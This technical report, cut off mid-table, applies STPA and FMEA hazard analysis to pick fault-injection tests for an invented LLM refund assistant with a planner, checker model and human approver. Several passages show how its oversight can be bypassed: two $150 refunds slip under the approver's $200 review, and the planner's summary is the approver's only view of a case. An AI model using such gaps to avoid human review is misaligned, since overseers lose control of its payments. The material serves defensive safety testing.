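# Choosing fault-injection targets in AI products with STPA and FMEA

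## What hazard analysis and fault injection are, and why targets must be chosen

Fault injection tests a system by deliberately breaking part of it, under controlled conditions, to see what the rest does. A tester might delay a reply, drop a message or replace a correct number with a wrong one. In hazard analysis, a team works out on paper what harm a system could do and how that harm could come about. Engineers can do either without the other, but combining them helps when there are too many possible faults to test. A product built around a language model can go wrong in so many places, in so many ways and at so many moments that no team can try them all, and a hazard analysis gives the team a reason to try some faults before others. This report covers two methods of analysis, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

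### The refund assistant

The example here is an invented refund assistant for an online shop. A language model, the planner, reads the customer's message, decides what to do and calls tools. A retriever finds passages in the shop's policy documents. An order-lookup tool returns what the customer bought and when, and a refund tool pays money back. A second language model, the checker, reads the planner's draft decision and passes or rejects it. A conversation memory keeps notes from earlier turns. A human approver decides on large refunds, say those above $200.

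These parts exchange messages, and a tester can tamper with a message in transit. An injection point is any component or interface where a fault enters, and the assistant has nine of them.

| Injection point | What travels there | A fault a tester could put there |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The customer's request | The second half of the request is missing |
| Retrieved policy text | Passages from the retriever to the planner | Last year's refund window replaces this year's |
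| Order-lookup reply | Order status, date and price | The reply shows the order as it stood yesterday |
| Refund call | The planner's instruction to the refund tool | The call goes through twice |
| Refund reply | The refund tool's confirmation | The confirmation never arrives |
| Draft sent to the checker | The planner's proposed decision and reasons | The reasons stop halfway |
| Checker verdict | Pass or reject | A reject turns into a pass |
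| Memory read | Notes from earlier in the conversation | The notes belong to another customer |
| Approval request | The case summary for the human approver | The request turns up an hour late |

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, mostly following the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

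Suppose somebody forgot to remove last year's refund policy from the document store. The leftover page is a fault. It stays dormant until a customer asks about a return and the retriever picks the old page. The planner's context then contains a 60-day refund limit instead of the correct 30 days, which is an error that isn't visible from outside the system. If the assistant goes on to refund a 45-day-old order, it has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, as Avižienis and colleagues point out. Here, the checker might reject the draft before the customer sees it.

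Whether an event counts as a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary. As a separate component, the retriever had already failed when it returned the old page, and that failure is an external fault for the planner. A tester who wants to know how the planner handles bad policy text can therefore leave the retriever unchanged and replace the text before it reaches the planner.

A silent failure produces a wrong result without an error message, a timeout or any other alarm. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected communication faults into systems of cooperating language-model agents and recorded how often the resulting failures were silent. Of 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate failure signal. The share was 76.2% where the fault had removed part of a message's content. A message with missing content is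 still well formed, so the next agent carries on with it.

### The five parts of an injection

Testers specify injections in slightly different ways. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) specifies each injection by fault type, location and time. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) specifies each injection into a surgical robot's software by its location in the code, trigger condition and target variable. For a product like the refund assistant, it helps to record the injection point, fault type, trigger, duration and oracle.

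The fault type is what goes wrong at the injection point. For a car's sensors, each type is a formula. If *h(t)* is the healthy signal at time *t*, a gain fault delivers *g·h(t)* for a constant *g*, a delay fault delivers *h(t − τ)*, and a stuck-at fault delivers a constant *b* regardless of *h(t)*. Abboush and colleagues use eight such types. With text, a formula can cut a policy passage short but can't make it subtly wrong, so somebody has to write the wrong version.

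The trigger is the condition or moment at which a fault takes effect. If it never occurs, the run doesn't test the fault. An injected fault is activated when its trigger occurs and it changes something in the run as a result. Zhou and colleagues found that some of their runs ended before the message they meant to corrupt existed. They marked those faults as not applied and based their analysis on the 15,882 that did reach their target. A campaign that counts scheduled faults instead of activated ones will make a product look sturdier than it is.

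A fault's duration is easy to forget. If an order lookup fails once, the planner can retry it and will probably succeed, but if the lookup keeps failing for the rest of the conversation, the planner has to give up or guess.

The last element is the oracle, the rule for deciding whether a run ended in a hazard. Abboush and colleagues record a "golden run" without faults and compare the faulty run against it. This works for their system, a car model on a test bench. But a language model can word the same answer differently each time, so two fault-free runs of the refund assistant can differ, and a line-by-line comparison would flag harmless differences. A better oracle checks the outcome, in this case whether the shop paid out money against its policy.

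A complete injection might replace the order-lookup reply with yesterday's record the first time the planner looks up an order after the customer has changed the request. The fault affects only that one reply. The run counts as hazardous if the refund tool refunds an order that the shop has already refunded.

Fault injection resembles mutation testing, in which developers plant small bugs in a program to find out whether their test suite catches them. Dependability studies instead examine whether a fault becomes active, whether anything detects or contains it, and how far it spreads, so *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) warns that a mutant useful for grading tests may not resemble a fault that survives into production.

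### FMEA and STPA

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) dates safety engineering techniques back to the 1950s. *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, a software vendor's guide, counts FMEA among the earliest techniques for analysing faults. In FMEA, the team lists the ways each component or interface could fail (its failure modes), traces how each failure would affect the rest of the system, and scores the result on a worksheet. For the refund assistant, one line might read "order-lookup tool returns an out-of-date record", with a double refund as the effect.

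STPA, developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, is newer than FMEA, and the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) describes it as "relatively new". It is based on an accident model called STAMP, which draws on systems theory. Systems theory was developed after the Second World War to study systems whose parts are too interconnected to analyze separately. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Some parts of a system command others and receive feedback from them, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. An STPA team starts with the losses it will not accept and works back to the commands, and then the circumstances, that could cause them.

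The most important difference between the methods for choosing what to inject is that FMEA starts from parts that fail, while STPA also covers harm from parts that work as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals in those sensors. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software was already running when the legs unfolded because its developers had started it early to even out the processor load. Although the sensors behaved normally and the software met its requirements, the software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

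The refund assistant could go wrong in the same way. A customer asks for a $300 refund on a two-item order. The planner handles refunds item by item, so it makes two calls of $150 each. Both are below the $200 limit, so the human approver sees neither. The refund tool and the limit both work, but the shop refunds $300 without the review the limit was meant to guarantee. A team checking a parts list for breakages could easily miss this.

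The contrast is a little less sharp than it sounds, because "failure" means different things in the two literatures. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows a specification that did not properly describe its function. By that definition, the lander's software did fail. An FMEA team with a broad idea of failure modes could have listed "shuts engines down too early" as one of the software's failure modes. STPA's advantage is that it prompts the team to ask when a shutdown command would be unsafe, so finding this failure mode depends less on someone happening to think of it.

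Leveson and Thomas go further and say that in all the comparisons made, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. Both advocate STPA, and their handbook cites workshop presentations as evidence, so the claim needs support from people with less at stake.

STPA also covers hazards that can occur without anything breaking. To test for these, a team injects the circumstances that lead to the hazard. A tester of the lander would feed in a touchdown signal while the legs unfold. A tester of the refund assistant might leave every message intact and choose a two-item order. The refund test is a test scenario with no fault in it, so a team that plans tests only for broken components will never run it.

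Few developers of ordinary machine-learning products use either method. Hong and colleagues report that, outside fields such as autonomous driving, most studies only discuss how one might apply them. They attribute this to the labour involved and the shortage of safety expertise among developers.

### What safety standards ask for

The industries that do use these methods work under standards that explicitly call for fault injection. *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (Farooqui and Sangchoolie, 2023) cites two: IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, and ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles. Both recommend fault injection as a way to show that malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems will not violate the safety requirements. In practice this often means testing the safety mechanisms themselves, since a watchdog or a fallback mode does nothing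 visible until something goes wrong.

Rana, Staron and colleagues, in *Increasing Efficiency of ISO 26262 Verification and Validation* (2013), found that the first edition of ISO 26262 recommends fault injection at six stages of testing, from hardware integration and single software units up to the whole vehicle. The strength of the recommendation depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a risk class that runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the standard's tables mark each method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither for each level. Two tool vendors report the marks for fault injection differently. Parasoft, writing about the 2018 edition, says it is highly recommended at C and D, while Rapita Systems reproduces a table that marks it as highly recommended only at D. They may be using different editions or test stages,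 but in both accounts the recommendation is stronger at higher risk levels.

The team still has to decide which faults to inject. Abboush and colleagues write that practitioners in the car industry choose either at random or exhaustively, depending on their expertise. Random choice may leave too few representative cases, and exhaustive choice produces an endless list. An obvious remedy is to pick targets using the safety analysis that the team has to do anyway, and *From Safety Analyses to Experimental Validation of Automotive Embedded Systems* proposed something similar for cars.

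These standards do not cover the refund assistant. ISO 26262 applies to vehicles, as does ISO/PAS 8800, which extends it to AI components, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). A shop can therefore choose whether to inject faults into its assistant and set its own budget for doing so.

### Counting the possible faults

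That budget would have to cover 270 single faults if each of the nine injection points could have six types of fault at five different moments. The six fault types are a message that goes missing, arrives late, arrives twice, arrives cut short, carries out-of-date content or carries altered content. The five moments are the first use of an injection point in a conversation, a later use, the first use after the customer changes the request, a retry after a timeout, and any use while an approval is pending.

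Pairs of faults matter too, because a second fault can disable the safeguard that would have caught the first. An out-of-date policy passage and a flipped checker verdict may each do no harm alone, but together they can let a bad draft through. Abboush and colleagues allow up to two faults at once, a limit they take from ISO 26262. With 270 faults, there are 270 × 269 / 2 = 36,315 possible pairs.

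One run per fault is too few, since the same fault may cause harm on one run and none on the next. At 20 runs each, the single faults take 5,400 runs and the pairs take 726,300. Even 20 runs have about a 36% chance of missing a hazard that occurs in one run out of twenty.

The assistant and these numbers are illustrative. If a run takes a minute, 5,400 runs take under four days on one machine, which is feasible for many teams. Testing the pairs would take more than 500 days. Using parallel machines would shorten the wait but not lower the bill for model calls. The results also may not carry over when someone changes the model or the prompt. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues needed more than 29,000 runs for a study that injected faults at only three kinds of message boundary, though across 100 tasks and several system designs.

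The count is also too high in some ways and too low in others. It includes some combinations that make no sense, and 675 of the pairs put two faults into the same point at the same moment. But the nine points leave out the approver's answer and whatever the planner writes to memory, and the count ignores duration. The largest omission comes from counting "altered content" as a single fault type. A refund call can carry the wrong amount, order or account, and a policy passage can be wrong in any number of ways. Even each of the 270 single faults is a family of faults that nobody can test exhaustively.

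*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls brute-force fault-injection campaigns on complex automotive chips prohibitively expensive. Farooqui and Sangchoolie say that most runs in an exhaustive campaign would contribute little to the safety analysis.

Choosing targets through hazard analysis does not by itself make fault injection informative. Alemzadeh and colleagues used an STPA to choose targets in a surgical robot and ran 2,146 injections, but most of the faults either had no visible effect or crashed the system before the logger recorded one. One reason was that some injected values lay within the variable's normal range, so they were harmless even though the target was worth testing.

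## Describing the product for STPA as losses, hazards and control loops

STPA has four steps. The team first states the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, a diagram of the system's commands and feedback. In the last two steps, the team looks for unsafe commands and their causes. The first two steps determine what counts as harm and where a tester could interfere, so a mistake in them affects every test the team picks later. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the use of STPA on frontier AI systems as recent, and there is no standard way yet to draw a product like the refund assistant.

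### Losses and hazards

To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the system's stakeholders, asking what each one values, and turning each value into a loss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a calendar assistant that moves clashing meetings and emails the people affected. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value timely notice, so a late email is also a loss. A team that thought only about the user could easily have left out these attendees, who never use the assistant themselves.

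For the refund assistant, the shop wants to keep its money, the customer wants any refund that is due, and other customers want their details kept private. That gives three losses:

- L1: The shop pays money it did not owe and never gets it back.
- L2: A customer never receives a refund that the shop owes.
- L3: Somebody learns another customer's private details.

The approver's wasted time could be a fourth. If the team decides to ignore it, Leveson and Thomas recommend writing that decision down.

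A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's environment. Leveson and Thomas use the example of a nuclear power plant that releases radioactive material. Whether anybody dies depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the engineers can't control. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard. A wrongly paid refund is similar, because the shop controls the payment but not whether the customer sends the money back.

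| Hazard | Worst-case conditions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| H1: The assistant has paid a refund that the policy does not allow | The customer keeps the money | L1 |
| H2: The shop has paid more than $200 on one order without human review | The shop did not owe the money, and the customer keeps it | L1 |
| H3: A refund the shop owes is still unpaid after the promised date | The customer gives up | L2 |
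| H4: A conversation contains another customer's details | The customer reads them | L3 |

H2 covers the two-item order that the planner split into two refunds of $150.

The oracle can also check these hazards at the end of a run. For H1 it needs only the payment record, whereas checking L1 would mean waiting to see whether the customer returned the money. The hazards have to be worded concretely for this to work. A tester couldn't check "The assistant makes an unsafe refund", and Leveson and Thomas advise against using "unsafe" in a hazard because the hazard is supposed to define what is unsafe.

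In STPA, it is easy to list causes as hazards by mistake. In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analysed a tool at the Aerospace Corporation that reads managers' weekly reports. One language model picks out negative items, and a second compares them across customers to find shared risks. Their list of hazards includes the tool overlooking an important risk, which is a state of the whole system. But it also includes causes, such as malware in an open-source model and managers leaving bad news out of their reports. The two need to be listed separately for fault injection, because testers inject causes and then look for the hazards that result.

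A safety constraint restates a hazard as a rule the product must follow. H1 becomes "the assistant must not pay a refund that the policy does not allow". Leveson and Thomas add constraints for when prevention fails, such as "if the assistant pays a wrong refund, somebody must detect it and recover the money". This second kind needs a different test, in which a tester deliberately lets a wrong refund through and checks whether anybody notices.

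### Drawing the control structure

A control structure consists of controllers, the processes they control, the commands that go down and the feedback that comes back up. Parts with more authority are placed higher. Arrows also show information that is neither a command nor feedback. The table below lists the controllers around the refund assistant, from the top down, and adds the staff who maintain the shop's policy pages.

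| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy staff | The policy documents | Edits to the pages | None |
| Human approver | The planner, for large refunds | Approve or refuse | The planner's case summary |
| Checker | The planner | Pass or reject | The draft decision and its reasons |
| Planner | The refund tool | The refund call | The refund reply and the order record |
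| Refund tool | The payment | An instruction to the payment provider | The provider's receipt |

The diagram's other seven messages are the customer's request, the planner's answer, the search query, the policy passages that come back, the order number sent to the lookup tool, the notes the planner writes to memory, and the notes it later reads from memory.

The diagram has 17 arrows (five commands, five pieces of feedback and these seven messages), and each is a candidate injection point. Nine of them were already on the list of injection points for the assistant. The other eight are the edits to the policy pages, the approver's answer, the payment instruction, its receipt, the search query, the order number, the memory write and the answer to the customer. Each arrow can have six types of fault at five moments, so the eight additions raise the number of single faults from 270 to 510. The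 team needs the hazards and the search for unsafe commands to shorten the list of faults.

An arrow also shows only that information passes from one part to another. Leveson and Thomas point out that a command to a remotely piloted aircraft may go through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a transmitter, a satellite and a receiver, all of which the first diagram can leave out. A refund call might likewise pass through a parser, a validation step and a queue. The tester can see from the arrow what to corrupt, but somebody who knows the implementation has to identify where to inject the fault.

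Crombie and Byrne list 21 ways a control loop can go wrong. Nine of them concern what happens between a command and its effect. For instance, the command may never arrive, the receiver may carry it out badly, or the process may react when no command has reached it. For the refund call, a tester could drop the call, have the tool accept it without paying, have the tool pay the wrong amount, or make a payment that nobody requested. All four faults concern one arrow, but they test different safeguards. A retry might fix the dropped call, but it wouldn't prevent the unrequested payment.

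### Finding the feedback that is missing

Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator in which the brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software didn't show this, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Giving pilots the missing feedback was a better solution than strengthening the pedals, which would have treated only the symptom.

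To look for such gaps, the team can write down what each controller is responsible for, what information it needs to do that job, and which arrow supplies that information. If no arrow supplies it, feedback is missing. Three of the refund assistant's controllers have such a gap.

The approver is supposed to review every order on which the shop pays more than $200. That requires knowing the total paid on each order, but the approver sees only the cases the planner sends. Nothing in the product would reveal the two $150 refunds.

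The checker is supposed to stop refunds that break the policy, but it receives only the planner's draft. The refund tool's reply goes only to the planner, so if a fault changes a $30 refund to $130 after the checker has passed the draft, the checker can't catch the error.

The policy staff receive no feedback, so if they forget to delete last year's page, they get no warning that the planner is still using it.

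When a feedback arrow is missing from the diagram, there is no message to corrupt, so the tester causes the error that the feedback would have revealed and checks whether anything else reveals it. For the checker, that means changing the amount in the refund call after the verdict. These tests should be among the first to run because they target silent failures, and the missing arrow is already a reason to expect one.

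Published analyses have found similar gaps. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analysed a text-to-image product whose team sets up a classifier to block harmful images but gets no feedback from it. The team would have no direct way of finding out if the classifier blocked too much or too little. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), an STPA of a hazard-analysis tool that uses a language model, identified an unlogged call to the model as a hazard.

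### When the controller is a learned model

In STPA, a controller has a control algorithm, which determines the commands it gives, and a process model, which represents the state of the thing it controls. In ordinary software, an engineer can read both. If a program allows refunds for orders up to 30 days old, that rule is part of the control algorithm and the stored order date is part of the process model.

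The planner contains no such rule. Its control algorithm is in the weights of a neural network, and the prompt only steers it. The team can't rule out a bad refund call by reading code, so it has to assume that the planner may issue any call the refund tool will accept. It also can't plant a fault in the algorithm by changing 30 to 60, as it could in a program. It can instead replace the planner's output with a bad call and watch the rest of the product, or corrupt the planner's inputs and watch the planner.

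The planner's process model is spread across several sources. The weights hold general notions about refunds from training, the prompt gives the $200 limit, and the retrieved text gives the refund window. The memory holds what the customer said earlier, and the lookup tool provides order details. These sources can contradict one another, and the team usually can't tell in advance which one the planner will follow. A tester can edit all of them except the weights, so it makes sense to create contradictions on purpose. If the prompt gives a 30-day refund window and the retrieved page gives 60 days, a request about a 45-day-old order will show which one the planner follows.

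Errors in this kind of process model can outlast the fault that caused them. Doshi and colleagues note that agents often add tool results to the model's context, where each result can influence all later reasoning. If the lookup tool returns yesterday's record once, that record may stay in the context until the conversation ends, even after a second lookup returns the right one.

A learned model can also change roles. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI can be both a controller and a controlled process. The planner is a controller when it calls the refund tool and a controlled process when the checker rejects its draft. When it writes the case summary for the approver, it acts as a sensor, because the approver knows the case only through that summary.

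The planner's role as the approver's sensor is easy to overlook, and it weakens the human review. If the planner has the wrong price for an order, it will ask for the wrong refund and probably put the same wrong price in the summary. The approver then sees a consistent request and has no reason to refuse it. A diagram that shows the approver only as a check on the planner hides this dependence. A team can test for it by corrupting the order record before the planner reads it, once with the approver seeing only the summary and once with the approver also seeing the original record. If the approver catches the error only in the second case, the product needs a feedback path from the original record directly to the approver.

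### PHASE

Rismani and colleagues followed the STPA handbook on three systems to learn how much of the method has to change for AI, then turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The first, from the Netherlands, uses linear regression to warn doctors about sepsis in premature babies. The second, from Canada, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to set insulin doses for an artificial pancreas. The third is a text-to-image generator that artists use for storyboards. They drew three diagrams for each system, covering different stages of development or use.

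PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but changes some, including the first, more than others. In that step, it counts harms such as lost privacy or creativity as losses, alongside injury and damage. It also draws the system boundary around the processes of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns.

In the second step, PHASE keeps controllers, commands and feedback but lets a component's role depend on how people use it. For example, Rismani and colleagues drew two versions of the diagram for the sepsis warning. In one, doctors are free to ignore the alarm, so it is feedback and the doctor is at the top. In the other, the hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm, so it is a command and the warning system is above the doctor.

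The third step, the search for unsafe commands, needed almost no change, though whether a command was unsafe often depended more on its social setting than on technical timing. The fourth step also worked well as it was, but PHASE adds scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change a model's capabilities and the safeguards no longer match them. Rismani and colleagues call this class unique to AI. That seems too strong, since ordinary software also gets updates, but retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

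In the insulin diagram, the dosing program receives information about the patient only through a glucose monitor, and there is no direct feedback from the patient to the program or the pump. A wrong reading could therefore lead to a wrong dose even if the patient feels ill, so the monitor's signal is an obvious place to inject a fault.

PHASE is detailed, but the evidence for it is limited. The lead author carried out the analyses and assessed with the co-authors how well the method had worked, with experts and published literature as a check on the hazards. Nobody compared the hazards with failures in operation, and there was little to compare them with, because the sepsis model was running without doctors acting on it and the insulin system was still at the research stage. Unlike the refund assistant, none of the three systems is an agent that calls tools. Barrett and colleagues also leave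 systems with several AI agents for later work. Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to tool-using agents, but only on their small calendar example. PHASE is a reasonable guide to diagramming the refund assistant, but nobody has shown that the resulting diagram would be complete.

### DeepSTPA

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) begins with a survey that found 144 papers, of which 31 applied STPA to systems that learn, most often autonomous vehicles. Nearly all of the 31 analysed only the finished system in operation. Two also modelled its development, and none looked inside the learned model. Only four went on to produce test cases, while the others stopped at safety requirements or design changes.

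The DeepSTPA method keeps the usual STPA steps but expands the control structure diagram. It adds the development stages, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment, with the developers as controllers. It also divides the model into its layers.

One example applies DeepSTPA to a car's automatic emergency brake controlled by a neural network. The network estimates how much reward each possible action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. An ordinary STPA diagram of the sensors, controller and brakes is enough to show that the network might fail to send the right signal, and DeepSTPA is used to find possible causes. During development, a developer might leave a goal out of the reward function or choose the wrong training settings. Inside the network, a layer that scans its input through a sliding window might lose detail because the window is too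 large or moves in steps that are too long. The network's estimate of the best reward might also be wrong.

Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA in finding hazards and their causes, but slower and more complex. These are their own qualitative ratings, not based on a count of hazards. They concede that the result isn't surprising, since a bigger diagram has more commands to examine. They report no experiment in which a network built with a bad window size caused the brake to fail. A second case, an object detector on an underwater vehicle, appears on the project's website but not in the paper. The braking case shows that the larger diagram prompts analysts to name causes that an operational diagram leaves out, but it doesn't show that those causes matter in practice.

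Some of the new entries also fit STPA awkwardly. A window size is a design setting rather than a command sent while the car is driving, so under the handbook's rules it would be a possible cause of an unsafe command. The distinction matters for testing because the team has to retrain the network to inject a wrong window size or an incomplete reward function, whereas corrupting a sensor signal takes a single run. Most faults from the development side are therefore better suited to a design review, unless training takes little time and compute.

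### How much to draw

Leveson and Thomas advise starting with an abstract diagram and adding detail where it helps. For a first attempt, the PHASE guideline suggests three or four controllers and controlled processes, with four or five commands. A small diagram keeps the work manageable. One pass through STPA for a single stage of the text-to-image system took Rismani's team 10 to 12 hours.

For fault injection, a team can sensibly stop dividing a component when it can no longer intercept or change anything inside it. It might split the planner into the code that assembles the prompt, the model itself and the code that parses the answer, because a tester can alter what passes between them. If the shop rents the model from a supplier, the team can't access the model's layers, so adding them to the diagram would not lead to any new tests. A team that runs its own model could have a reason to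 divide it further.

Control is also the best guide to whether training data belongs in the diagram. Crombie and Byrne included model tuning and training among their 13 control loops, which made sense in their case because the organisation used its own reports to adapt an open-source model. It could set a limit on false alarms and check the training results against it. The shop has no such control over the planner's training data.

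The supplier still belongs in the shop's diagram, as a single box with an arrow for model updates, because an update can change the planner even if nobody at the shop changes anything. The team can test the effect of an update by swapping in another model version and repeating the most important runs. The team should also draw the feedback through which the shop learns of an update. If there is none, the team has found another gap.

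### When the diagram is wrong

Leaving an arrow out of the diagram is the most damaging mistake, because the team won't inject faults into a connection it hasn't drawn. If the team forgets that the planner writes to memory, it may test what happens when the planner reads corrupted notes but never test whether the planner files a note under the wrong customer. H4 would still be on the list of hazards, but one of its most likely causes would be untested. This mistake is hard to discover because the campaign could still finish with a clean result.

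An arrow in the diagram with no matching connection in the product is less of a problem. Suppose the diagram shows the checker receiving the order record, but the checker gets only the draft. A fault placed on that arrow will never activate, so a team that counts activated faults will notice the mistake.

Leveson and Thomas say that confusing a command with feedback usually makes little difference, because a later step examines missing and delayed feedback and finds the same scenarios. Rismani and colleagues, however, consider it essential to capture how control shifts between people and AI. Both can be right. A tester who delays the sepsis alarm injects the fault at the same point and runs the same test whichever label the arrow has. But a false alarm is more dangerous if doctors have to obey it, and the team needs to know that when it decides how urgent the test is.

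Even a correct diagram may not show a shared weakness, because it shows functions and leaves out most physical connections. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a system for clearing smoke after a battery malfunction. The same malfunction shut down the unit that powered the system, so the valves could not move. In the refund assistant, the planner and the checker are separate boxes, but they may run on the same underlying model or receive the same outdated policy page. A single fault could then cause errors in both. The team should note such shared parts next to the diagram and inject faults into them directly, since testing the two boxes one at a time would make the checker look more independent than it is.

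Comparing the diagram with logs from ordinary runs catches some of these mistakes with little effort. Every recorded message should correspond to an arrow, and every arrow should eventually appear in the logs. The comparison can't reveal feedback the product needs but has never had, so the team still has to go through each controller's responsibilities by hand.

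## Deriving faults from unsafe control actions

The refund assistant's diagram has 17 arrows but doesn't show which to corrupt first. The team can decide using the unsafe commands and causes it finds in STPA's last two steps, and these findings are specific enough to turn into injections.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds:

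- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires. The planner never calls the refund tool for a refund the shop owes.
- The controller gives a command that does harm in that situation. The planner refunds an order outside the refund window.
- The controller gives the right command too early, too late or out of order. The planner refunds a large order before the approver has answered.
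- The controller stops a command too soon or keeps it up too long. This only applies to commands that last for a while, such as braking.

A refund call is over in an instant, so it can't be stopped too soon or applied too long, which is the last kind of unsafe control action. An approval might be applied too long if it stays valid after the refund it was meant for and the planner can reuse it. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), which describes a separate check between an agent's reasoning and its actions, gives an approval used twice as an example of an action happening out of order or more often than allowed.

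Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete, but a team can still overlook cases within them. For example, a command that carries a number can be wrong because the number is too high or too low. If the shop owes a customer $30 and the planner refunds $130, the planner was right to call the refund tool, but the amount made the call unsafe.

A full entry names the controller, the kind of unsafe control action, the command, the context and the hazard. For the refund assistant, an entry could be "the planner gives the refund call when the shop has already refunded the order (H1)". The context has to describe what is actually true. "When the planner wrongly treats the order as not yet refunded" would be a mistake here because it describes a possible cause of the unsafe command, and causes come in the next step. Testers need the context and the cause kept separate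 because they have to set up the true state before they can try different causes.

The entry stays on the list even if the refund tool already rejects duplicate calls, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which that safeguard doesn't work.

### The context table for a refund

*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) introduced a table for finding hazardous contexts, which analysts had previously thought of one at a time. The analyst breaks the context into variables, each with a few possible values, and lists the combinations. For each combination, the analyst decides whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be. Thomas's main example is a controller for train doors, where the variables include whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an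 emergency.

The variables come from the hazards. For the refund call, H1 (a refund the policy does not allow) depends on whether the order is eligible and whether the shop has already refunded the same items. H2 (more than $200 paid on one order without human review) depends on whether any required approval is present. If the order needs no approval, the approval condition counts as met.

| Order eligible? | Already refunded? | Required approval present? | Giving the refund | Withholding the refund |
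|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Safe | Hazardous (H3) |
| Yes | No | No | Hazardous (H2) | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hazardous (H1) | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | No | Hazardous (H1, H2) | Safe |
| No | No | Yes | Hazardous (H1) | Safe |
| No | No | No | Hazardous (H1, H2) | Safe |
| No | Yes | Yes | Hazardous (H1) | Safe |
| No | Yes | No | Hazardous (H1, H2) | Safe |

Giving the refund is hazardous in seven of the eight contexts, and withholding it is hazardous in one. The seven contexts fall under three unsafe control actions: refunding an ineligible order, refunding an order twice, and refunding without a required approval. The fourth unsafe control action is withholding a refund that is due.

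Withholding the refund is safe when an eligible order lacks its approval, even though the customer is still waiting, because the planner should request approval before paying. If the approver never answers, H3 (a refund still unpaid after the promised date) follows. Failing to answer is the approver's unsafe control action, and the approver's commands need a separate table.

Thomas adds columns for commands that come too early or too late. In the top row, a late refund leads to H3. A refund issued too early, before the approver has answered, is already in the table as a refund without approval. Thomas prefers to state timing as a condition like this where possible. For a space station's robotic arm, he replaces "captures the vehicle too early" with capturing it while its thrusters are on, which is a condition an engineer can check.

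Each context in the refund table has exactly one safe choice, which isn't true of every product. Thomas also analysed the command to close a steam valve in a nuclear power plant. In seven of his 16 contexts, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, he found that earlier safety analyses may not have covered those contexts. A team that finds such a conflict has to decide what the product should do before it can write an oracle.

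Tables grow quickly with the number of variables and values. In *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) analysed a cruise control built from Lego robots, with three variables of five values each. That gave 125 combinations per command, which they cut to 25 by keeping just enough rows to include every pair of values from different variables. Their tools then turn the hazardous rows into logical rules, check a model of the software against those rules and generate test cases from the model. These tests use only input values within the normal range, so they don't inject faults.

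Cutting the table down to rows that cover every pair of values can remove a hazardous context. With three yes-or-no conditions, four rows are enough, and there are two ways to choose them. One of the two omits the only context in which withholding the refund is hazardous. The full table has only eight rows, so there is no reason to take that risk.

A context table is also limited by its choice of variables, as Thomas acknowledges. This one has no variable for the refund amount or the account that receives the money, so even its safe row would allow a $130 refund on a $30 item.

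### Loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might still lead to a hazard. The cause can lie in the controller, in the feedback and other information it receives, in the control path that carries the command, or in the controlled process. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), the procedure is to consider every unsafe control action under each of these four classes of cause. The refund call has four unsafe control actions, so there are 16 combinations to examine.

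| Class | Example for the refund call | Injection point | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The planner has the right information but ignores the refund window | Refund call | A call for an ineligible order replaces the planner's output |
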